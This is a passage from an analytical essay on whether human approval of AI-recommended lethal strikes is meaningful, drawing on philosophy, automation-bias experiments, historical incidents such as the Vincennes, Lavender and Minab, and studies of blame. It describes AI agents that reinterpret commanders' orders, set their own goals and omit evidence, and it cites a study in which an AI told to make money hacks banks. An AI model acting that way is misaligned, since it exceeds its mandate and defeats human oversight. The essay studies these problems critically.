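Even so, the first premise may be too strong. On Himmelreich's account of risk, a commander who lays a minefield controls the danger to ships, even though their judgment does not explain why one ship hit a mine and the next didn't. Davidovic could reply that an agent, unlike a mine, can reinterpret the commander's orders. An agent told to "maintain air superiority" over a sector may determine for itself what counts as a threat there, so the commander may not know even what kind of target they have authorised.

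Davidovic accepts that people need not decide every step, but she thinks that at some point their judgment is too far removed from the outcome. The judgment people exercise when they develop and test an agent may not be enough, because the agent creates its own goals and changes its plans, so neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's may explain what it did.

Davidovic accepts that real human oversight of the agent while it works would satisfy some of those who want human judgment. But an agent makes too many decisions too quickly for a person to follow, so another AI system would have to monitor it. The person would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected, not whether Christo is a soldier.

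The most important objection about the approver is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic compares this person with a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene of a murder and that the accused has the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out that a video gives the accused an alibi. She charges an innocent man mainly because of what the officer left out, and her signing the papers explains very little.

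The comparison works well for an approver who sees only what the agent has selected, but less well for one who can ask for more evidence, as a prosecutor usually can. Commanders have also always relied on subordinates to decide what to show them. But a subordinate who leaves something out has made a judgment and can be asked about it, whereas an agent may leave something out without anyone having considered it.

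Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents to fuse data for lethal strikes under current or foreseeable conditions. But she rejects a ban as unrealistic, because many industries already use agents for similar tasks and militaries have begun to. She leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world.

As a fallback, she proposes that governments do four things. They should stop relying on human judgment to reduce risk where it can't be effective, and develop better tests, including tests of people and agents working together. They should also require oversight mechanisms, including some built from rules that no language model interprets, and limit how far human judgment can be from the outcome, depending on whether they want it for safety, responsibility or something else. The first proposal comes close to the case for removing the approver, since she calls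 a final sign-off in these circumstances "little more than window-dressing". But the agents aren't acceptable just because a ban is unrealistic, and a commander who accepts her argument and has a choice should still decline to use them.

Four years earlier, Davidovic had been sceptical about demanding a human in the loop at all. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), she saw no significant moral difference between picking out one target and describing which targets to attack inside a box one has drawn on a map, provided the information is equally good. She doubted that we have a moral reason to add a person to confirm each target if the system works at least as well without one.

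She also explained how testing can make human control illusory. Suppose software correctly identifies legitimate targets, but testers distrust it whenever something nearby looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, and the testers start to agree with the software. Accuracy improves, but only because the developers have made the software's recommendations easier to accept. If the object beside a later target really is a school bus, the approver may never see it.

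The two articles are mostly compatible. Whoever draws the box has decided what counts as a target, but the agent largely decides this for itself. The main difference is that in 2022 Davidovic thought the moral question was about what works best, while in 2026 she argues from a requirement of human judgment that most policymakers and scholars accept. Her 2026 conclusion depends on that requirement, and someone who still held her earlier view could ask why the requirement matters if the agents kill fewer civilians.

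### Machine speed and systematic killing

Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that people can keep the level of control that a morally meaningful decision requires. People who work with computers under time pressure tend to reason quickly and automatically, overlooking missing evidence and fitting fragments into a familiar story. They also can't see what the system has learned from. An operator may know a commander's biases and object to a questionable order, but they don't know the software's biases, and frequent updates make these hard to learn through experience. The machine may also be too fast for human control, as with Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles and finishes its work within seconds.

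More time would help with some of this, and the military can usually allow it in a planned attack, but it would not show the analyst what the software had learned. If Schwarz is right, an hour with Christo's file would not give the analyst real control without another way to check who Christo was, such as asking someone in the town. Schwarz still thinks the demand for meaningful human control is useful, because it preserves some human involvement and counters the idea that full autonomy is inevitable.

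In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue that systematic killing is dangerous in itself. They are answering the claim that machines will behave better than soldiers because machines feel no rage or fear. They point out that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic. They don't equate autonomous weapons with genocide, but they think milder forms of the same processes can weaken restraint. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting enemy dead, and soldiers came to see anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy.

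Renic and Schwarz use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how restraint weakens. It weakens when an authority approves the killing, routine gives people fewer occasions to question it, and they come to see their victims as less than human. Renic and Schwarz think AI strengthens each effect, because operators defer to the machine as an authority, their work is reduced to following a procedure, and they know the target only as a pattern in data.

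These examples are a problem for the view that having a person in the chain is enough. Soldiers did the killing in Vietnam, and people approved American drone strikes, which Barack Obama later said had started "becoming too easy". The examples are weaker evidence that autonomy would make matters worse, because the policies behind them might have led to wrongful deaths with any technology. Renic and Schwarz accept that systems can also restrain violence, as the law of war does. They worry about systems that give nobody a chance to notice that the rules have picked out the wrong person.

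### What respect requires

Renic and Schwarz also object that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, because they cannot recognise everything that determines whether someone is a legitimate target. Sparrow, whose earlier argument was about responsibility, makes a related objection in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. An attack must respond to something about him, such as his being a combatant, and not only to the situation. If a weapon selects the target, it may seem that nobody has treated him as a person.

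Sparrow thinks this argument is insufficient on its own. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there, and nobody knows in advance who will set off a mine. If those weapons are compatible with respect, an autonomous weapon could be too. He therefore adds that convention partly determines what counts as respectful. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill people, and he takes this to mean that most people think such killing treats the victims like vermin.

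Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, reply that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory". They add that if it would be permissible to send soldiers, and autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, then using the weapons is consistent with respect. This is plausible, since it is hard to see how choosing the method more likely to kill a family would respect them.

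Sparrow had already partly answered this. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't defend himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. And if civilians say they would rather face robots than badly trained troops, their consent is hardly free, because the attacker gave them only those options. So a lower death toll doesn't excuse negligence, but a commander who could use either robots or troops carefully still has a strong reason to choose whichever kills fewer people.

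The appeal to convention has its own problems. The hostility in the survey might reflect a fear that robots will make mistakes, and it might fade as people get used to robots. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

If the dignity argument succeeds, it seems to condemn most nominal approval too. The analyst was in no position to judge whether Christo was someone a soldier may kill. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* extends the concern about respect to decision-support systems. It responds to the military analyst Paul Scharre, who objects that war has no tradition of granting enemies a dignified death. It replies that the concern is what moral agents owe each other, not how horrible the death is. Approval from someone who knows almost nothing about Christo hardly seems to give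 him the respect he is owed.

Nominal approval arguably has a slight advantage over autonomy, but only when the screen shows something as obvious as a small child, whom the analyst would have recognised and refused to target. Any human decision may also be more respectful than none by convention, but people who find a human decision reassuring presumably imagine someone who considers the target. If they learned what the analyst actually did, they might find it just as disrespectful as having no human decide, or more so because of the pretence.

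The cruise missile suggests a better defence. The officer who fires it may know only the coordinates, but somebody has usually already judged that the building there is a legitimate target. If that judgement is enough for respect, Christo's analyst could have been a mere formality as long as someone earlier in the chain had properly considered Christo, but nobody had.

### Missiles that arrive in seconds

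Missile defence is a hard case for anyone who wants a person to judge each attack. The US Navy's Aegis system, which dates from the 1970s, can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. Commanders choose in advance how much it may do by itself against each kind of threat (Davidovic, 2022). In automatic mode, both Aegis and the Patriot air-defence system count as autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, according to Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018). If a person had to study every incoming missile, some would hit the ship, and it is hard to believe that the crew should die to preserve human control.

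Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions lead to a more sensible conclusion. On the open sea, very few things other than missiles fly low and fast towards a warship, so the system may well track the facts that matter. A commander who knows how it identifies missiles, and who decides when to switch it on, can satisfy the tracing condition. Respect is less of a concern because missiles carry no people.

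The setting can matter as much as the weapon. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons might identify targets reliably in restricted settings with few civilian objects, such as anti-submarine warfare, although the weapons may still fail to recognise an enemy who has surrendered. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), his rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, he notes that a military can use even anti-personnel mines to defend a fixed installation, in a marked area fenced off from civilians.

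Near a busy air route, the same ship might be unable to rely on its automatic mode to spare an airliner. The commander would then have to switch it off or move away, even if both options put the crew in more danger, and this is a real drawback of the position. But the case for automatic missile defence doesn't extend to the software that scored Christo, because a missile's speed and direction are far better evidence of what it is than a man's posts and contacts are of whether he is a soldier.

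If supporters of meaningful human control allow missile defence, they can no longer demand that a person judge every attack. Their view is then close to that of people who would remove the approver and set limits in advance. The two camps still disagree about a weapon that performs well in tests but that nobody understands well enough to predict. Heller would allow it if it complied with the law at least as well as soldiers do, but supporters of meaningful human control would not use it.

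### An enemy who does not hold back

Suppose the enemy lets its software strike with no real human control and attacks faster as a result. Renic and Schwarz report that in 2021 the American general John Murray asked whether a person could pick out which drones in a swarm to engage and make 100 individual decisions. If the drones carry nobody, the military can treat them much like missiles. The choice is harder when only a quick strike on the people launching them would save lives. Holding fire can kill people too. If Christo was a soldier, rockets from his trucks may have hit a town.

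The speed a military would lose depends on what the approvers need. At the pace of the first day of the Iran war, half an hour of analyst time for each of 1,000 targets would total 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. A large military could presumably manage that, especially if it prepared many of the targets before the war. The delay would matter much more for targets that move, and half an hour may be useless if only a translator or a patrol can supply the missing fact.

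In some wars, though, insisting on real control might cause more deaths than it prevented, or lead to defeat. Supporters could treat the requirement like the ban on chemical weapons, which many people think binds a state even if its enemy ignores it. Sparrow compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with the one against chemical weapons. But he also says states would have to weigh the ethical case for a treaty against the military advantage they might give up, and he leaves open which should prevail.

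The comparison is most convincing if autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. If the main purpose of control is to prevent wrongful deaths, a state has to weigh those deaths against the ones that control would cause, and a sufficiently dangerous enemy could make control the worse choice. Even then, the emergency would justify at most a strike without real control. It would not make a nominal approver any better at judging the target, so the state would have no excuse for telling the public that a person had judged it.

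## How much control approvers have had in practice

Christo's analyst is fictional, so we can't learn from the story how often a real approver would catch a mistake. Researchers can measure this in experiments, up to a point, because they know which answers are wrong, but the participants have little at stake. For real decisions, we rely on a handful of cases that people investigated afterwards, mostly because something had gone badly wrong.

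### Following a machine's bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more that were partly hidden, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation described as coming from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

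Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology, and that people learn its limits as they come to know more. People who had got every practice aircraft right changed their answer on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right.

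These figures show how often people deferred, but not how often they were wrong to defer. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. For someone that unsure, following advice from a system described as extensively tested could be sensible.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closer to measuring mistakes. The researchers ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer, they counted how often people dropped a right answer because the AI gave a wrong one. Cadets did this in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

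The AI's advice was right in about half of those trials, so the rates roughly double when we count only the trials in which it was wrong. After adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimate these rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 12%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. This is doubtful because their count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it has not rejected advice. The cadets judged 1,180 aircraft in the easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes about 519 trials,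 close to the 516 the researchers counted.

The result about bad advice is still encouraging because it suggests that trained people can usually reject a machine's mistaken advice when they can see the evidence. But the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas Christo's analyst started from the software's score. The analyst also couldn't have told from the screen whether Christo was a soldier.

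*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports less reassuring results from two experiments in which people tried to tell enemies from civilians in images, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Listening to the robot cut their accuracy by about 20%. They were more willing to change a judgment from enemy to civilian than from civilian to enemy, so bad advice was more likely to make them spare an enemy than kill a civilian. This tendency might protect some civilians in a real kill chain, but only if approvers form their own view before they see the recommendation.

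Motivation may partly explain why some studies find automation bias and others do not. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found it used paid online workers, who gained by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. Military approvers are trained professionals with a great deal at stake, but those with hundreds of targets in the queue also have a strong reason to finish quickly.

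### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that people can trust a machine too little. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a weaker claim, that Aegis had the right data but did not label the plane an airliner. Aegis recorded the plane climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military code. Officers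 had to read the altitude from small numerical displays during a battle.

The captain had full authority to hold fire, so he was not a nominal approver in the usual sense. But he had only a few minutes, and the people he relied on to read the displays misinformed him. More authority would not have helped him, but a large display showing that the plane was climbing might have.

In the 2003 Iraq war, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake. In March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not respond. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide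 and believed they were under attack. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and taught them too little about false alarms.

In early April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, and the organisation's habit of defaulting to automated settings made that error harder to stop.

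The crew that shot down the Tornado had no quick way to check whether the missile on their system was real, and if it had been, they might have died by hesitating. It would therefore be unfair to say that they simply trusted a machine too much. Many nominal approvers also have no quick way to check a machine's output, although most of them are not in danger themselves.

These cases also show the limits of general advice about trusting machines. Telling crews to trust the system more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made accidents like the Patriot ones more likely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick when taking off from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer sets the right angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more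 likely. Kahn argues that putting a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. That seems right, but engineers can define a good launch precisely and test the computer on it repeatedly, while nobody can define or test for a civilian that precisely.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known reports of nominal approval concern Lavender, Israeli software that rates how likely people in Gaza are to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham, for an investigation published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, because intelligence staff had checked a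 sample of several hundred names by hand.

If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Approving all 37,000 at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Confirming that the target is male would catch any women among the 3,700, but it would not catch a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

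*Signals in the Noise* (2026) repeats the 20-second figure and adds that officers neither examined nor understood how the system classified people. But it relies on Abraham and Human Rights Watch, so it isn't independent confirmation. Israel has not published records of how long officers spent on each target, which would help settle the dispute.

Even if Kahn and colleagues are right about how much time approvers had, the approvers may have lacked the authority to apply a stricter standard than their commanders had set. If commanders had decided that 90% confidence was enough, an analyst could spend an hour on a file and still have to approve it.

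### What is known about Minab

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school in Minab on 28 February 2026. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, slightly more than the local prosecutor had, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The 178 deaths given in some reports include those from a strike on the city of Lamerd, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the Minab strike with an American missile.

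The school building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

AI's part in the strike is much less certain. The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, so almost everything known about AI's role comes from unnamed officials talking to journalists, and their accounts have shifted. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the mistake was probably a common human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026),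 three sources told CNN in July that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it.

By September, reports had begun to describe a larger role for AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, relayed American reports that Pentagon investigators attributed the strike on an Iranian primary school to flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. An intelligence analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but had recorded this in a system not connected to the main military database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

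In October, Bloomberg's sources said Maven had recommended the school's site as a target for the first day, EconoTimes reports. They also said specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. It did not report that software had ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person made the final decision.

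These accounts can be reconciled. People had let the records go out of date long before the war, so the original error was human. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven then turned the old record into a recommendation, and some staff took the recommendation as a sign that the record was sound. Maven's maker says the software was never responsible for that check. Lawfare argues that the real problem was the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. But software can make such a process more dangerous by speeding it up. Maven reportedly cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, which left more targets for people to re-verify and less time to do it.

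According to Semafor's report, people working from an out-of-date file had few grounds for questioning whether the site was still military unless they compared recent satellite photographs with older ones. An approver given ten more minutes with the same file might have made the same decision, but a current photograph or the analyst's note from 2019 might have saved the school. If CNN's sources are also right, some officials had a warning and the authority to wait, but decided not to. They would have had far more control than an approver who saw only the finished file.

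### Why Petrov could say no

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov overruled a machine on the night of 26 September 1983. He was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when Oko, a satellite system for detecting missile launches, reported an American attack. His job was to notify his superiors, who might have ordered a nuclear response. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds.

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* describes the information Petrov had. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner 25 days earlier, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union was expecting retaliation, which made an attack more believable. But Petrov's training had taught him that an American first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles at once, and Oko had detected only a few. He also knew that Oko had been on combat duty for only about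 a year, and he reported the alert as a false alarm.

Petrov had only minutes to decide, not much more time than Christo's analyst. But he knew, independently of the satellites, what a real attack should look like, and the alarm did not match. Christo's analyst had no comparable way to see that the score was wrong. Petrov's decision also counted for more because no colleague was waiting to confirm the alarm if he refused.

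The rarity of nuclear attacks also helped Petrov. Even a reliable system's alarms are probably false if the event they report almost never happens, so it was reasonable for him to start by doubting Oko. An approver whose software is right nine times in ten has reason to start by trusting it. Nominal approvers rarely get the evidence they would need to tell the bad recommendations from the good ones.

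Petrov's case is weak evidence that someone who has to approve hundreds of strikes would judge them well. He was an officer facing a single alarm, he later said he had been far from certain, and we remember him because he turned out to be right.

### A constructed example

We can't tell from these cases how many wrongful strikes approvers prevent, because investigators rarely study the strikes that someone stopped. An example with invented numbers shows how the answer could depend on the time approvers spend on each strike. Suppose that software recommends 1,000 strikes and 100 of them have the wrong target. An approver who spends 20 seconds on each strike needs 5.6 hours for the whole list and catches 5 of the mistakes, while one who spends ten minutes on each needs 167 hours and catches 60.

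Now suppose the military removes the approver. The commander can no longer count on anyone to catch mistakes later, so he or she requires more recent data, and only 80 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The table compares these arrangements with a few others, on the assumption that approvers catch the same proportion of mistakes with the stricter requirement as without it.

| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations | Mistakes caught | Wrongful strikes | Review time |
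|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds per target | 100 | 5 | 95 | 5.6 hours |
| Ten minutes per target | 100 | 60 | 40 | 167 hours |
| No approver, and the commander changes nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | None |
| No approver, and the commander tightens the system | 80 | 0 | 80 | None |
| Tightened system, 20 seconds per target | 80 | 4 | 76 | 5.6 hours |
| Tightened system, ten minutes per target | 80 | 48 | 32 | 167 hours |

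With these numbers, removing the approver leads to 80 wrongful strikes, compared with 95 under nominal approval and 40 under real review. This ranking is sensitive to the assumptions. If the hurried approver caught 25 mistakes instead of 5, nominal approval would lead to only 75 wrongful strikes, and removal would be the worst of the three options. If removal did not make the commander more careful, it would lead to 100 wrongful strikes, five more than nominal approval.

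The table also shows that the gain comes from tightening the system. A commander who tightened it and kept the hurried approver would do slightly better still, with 76 wrongful strikes. So the case for removal depends on the claim that commanders will tighten the system only if they lose the approver. That could be true, but we can't assume that commanders who rely more on machines will test them harder. The organisation behind the Patriot batteries defaulted to automated settings without making sure they were safe enough.

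Real review is worse than removing the approver if it catches fewer than 20 of the 100 mistakes. This could easily happen if approvers get more time but no better information. At Minab, reviewers could have spent ten minutes studying an outdated file and still approved the school as a target. The cadets kept their correct answers in most trials where the AI was wrong, which suggests that approvers can catch a much larger share of mistakes when they can see the relevant evidence.

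The catch rate may also fall as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, an approver who had just confirmed 99 correct ones in a row might not check the next one carefully. There would still be far fewer wrongful strikes than before, but the approver would deserve little credit for that.

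Software can be much less accurate than the example assumes. Air Force Times cites figures published in 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven has probably improved since then. But if 400 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and approvers caught the same proportions as before, 380 wrongful strikes would remain under nominal approval and 160 under real review. Removing the approver would then do better than real review only if the commander cut the mistakes from 400 to below 160.

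Quick approval can also lead to many more deaths than the error rate suggests, by allowing a much larger campaign. Careful review of 1,000 targets takes 167 hours. In that time, an approver who spends 20 seconds on each target could get through about 30,000. With the same error rate and the same proportion caught, that would mean 2,850 wrongful strikes instead of 40. This comparison is relevant only if the military has that many targets and enough weapons to attack them.

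Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western militaries cannot keep their current model of human oversight while targeting at machine speed. Human review looks more feasible for planned strikes. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of the roughly 13,000 targets that the United States struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war would take about 2,170 hours. That is 57 hours a day, or the work of seven or eight people on eight-hour shifts.

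The example leaves out some things that approvers are supposed to consider. Summers explains that in British doctrine a legal adviser says whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser says whether it should. A strike on the right person may still be unwise. The example also leaves out the sound strikes that a careful approver would delay or refuse, and it counts every mistake as equally bad. An approver who failed to stop mistaken strikes on five empty warehouses but stopped the strike on the school would have done far more good than one who stopped the warehouse strikes but allowed the one on the school.

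## Where blame falls with and without an approver

Suppose a military removes Christo's analyst, and a drone kills Christo because of a score nobody reviewed. Supporters of removal expect the blame to shift to the officer who set the threshold and the company that built the software. Critics expect it to disappear, because the officer and the company can each blame the other. Both predictions are partly about how people assign blame, which researchers have tested.

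### Whom people blame

Some of the clearest evidence is about cars. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked participants to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In other cases, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. When a human and a machine shared this mistake, participants blamed the machine less. In the first study (786 participants), human main drivers got about 17 points more blame than machine main drivers on a 100-point scale.

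A kill chain with an approver most resembles the car in which a machine drives and a human is supposed to catch its mistakes. When both failed, the machine's side, including the manufacturer, got an average of 57 points of blame. It got 68 when the second driver was also a machine, even though the first machine had done the same thing. In the second study, it got 60 with a human as backup and 76 when the car was fully autonomous. Removing the human therefore added 11 to 16 points to the blame for the car and its maker, much as supporters of removal would predict.

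The pattern did not hold in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and people blamed humans and machines about equally. The human drivers in these stories could also presumably have braked or steered, whereas a nominal approver's decision may have no effect on the outcome.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's story about the surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs the soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the rest that it was EMEX2, an AI that could make its own decisions. All of them rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

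Participants held Smith more responsible when he had sent the AI, EMEX2, than when he had sent a human pilot, Woods. The effect was similar in all three countries. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about EMEX2 would rate Smith as more responsible about two times in three. In the United States and Germany, participants did not clearly hold Smith responsible for what Woods did.

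Only some of the blame therefore moved up the chain of command. Participants gave EMEX2 a good deal of the responsibility, and they held Smith less responsible for its crime than other participants held Woods for his. The average for the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions. But EMEX2 can't apologise, lose its rank or go to prison, and the human beings received less blame when the machine flew the plane, so the critics of removal are partly right too.

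*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) supports the same conclusion outside war. Participants read about a case in which one party told another to make money, and the second decided by itself to hack banks. They put more blame on the party that did the hacking, whether it was a human or an AI. A commander who gives a machine a broad goal may likewise escape some of the blame for how the machine pursues it.

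Neither experiment included a nominal approver, since Woods flew the plane and chose to drop the bomb. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, studied a closer case. In three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, they varied how a drone's work was divided between the machine and a person. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the operator less the more autonomous the machine was. The public might therefore partly excuse an approver who only confirms what software has chosen. The experiments measured blame only for the operator, so they don't show whether anyone else was blamed more.

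Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blaming one party more led people to blame the other less, whether each was a human or a machine. If people judge strikes the same way, blaming the approver will somewhat reduce the blame on everyone else in the chain.

Public blame could also affect what approvers decide. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that might prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. An approver who expects similar treatment has a reason to approve a strike when in doubt, which makes them a poor safeguard.

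These ratings don't establish how much blame anyone deserves. Participants blamed the makers of the self-driving car less when a human had also failed to brake, although the human's failure wouldn't reduce any fault the makers had. Participants even gave some blame to passengers in fully autonomous cars. Kneer and Christen point out that their result will please philosophers who think commanders are responsible and worry those who think nobody is. The experiment can't show which group is right, because they disagree about what the right rating would have been.

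The ratings still matter in practice, since voters, jurors and investigating officers probably assign blame in the same way. Kneer and Christen warn that people with dubious motives could exploit this to shift blame to a machine, and they could presumably shift it to an approver just as easily.

Designers may be especially easy to overlook. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes computer simulations that defence consultants use to rehearse tactics, and that indirectly influence which weapons a military buys. The simulations include no civilians. The consultants take almost no responsibility for this, while a new lieutenant who has to fight with the resulting tools "feels the full brunt of accountability". People may be more willing to make designers pay than to condemn them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a study in which respondents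 held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

### Whom a court could convict

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person commits the war crime of attacking civilians only if they intend to target civilians, so an honest belief that Christo was a soldier would protect the analyst. The United States and Israel do not belong to the court, but its rules are a useful guide to what international criminal law can punish.

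A nominal approver therefore adds very little to the chances of a conviction. The less the analyst could find out about Christo, the better their defence would be. Removing the analyst removes someone a court would almost certainly have acquitted.

A commander who knows the truth is in a different position. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's work on how courts treat people who commit crimes through others. In Danaher's example, Grace mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is an innocent agent, and Grace is guilty. Similarly, if a commander knew that Christo merely ran a café and gave the analyst a file that left this out, the commander would be guilty of killing him through the analyst. Without an analyst, the commander would have used the weapon directly and been just as guilty.

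The International Criminal Court also recognises that leaders can commit crimes through an organisation they control. The German jurist Claus Roxin developed this idea for organisations whose members are interchangeable, so that an order is carried out even if one of them refuses. An analyst who could be replaced by a more willing colleague fits this description quite well. But the leader must still have intended the crime or known about it.

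The hard case is a commander who knows only the error rate. Over 1,000 strikes, the commander can be practically certain that some will kill civilians, but prosecutors usually have to prove a crime in a particular attack, and in each one the commander thought the target was probably a soldier.

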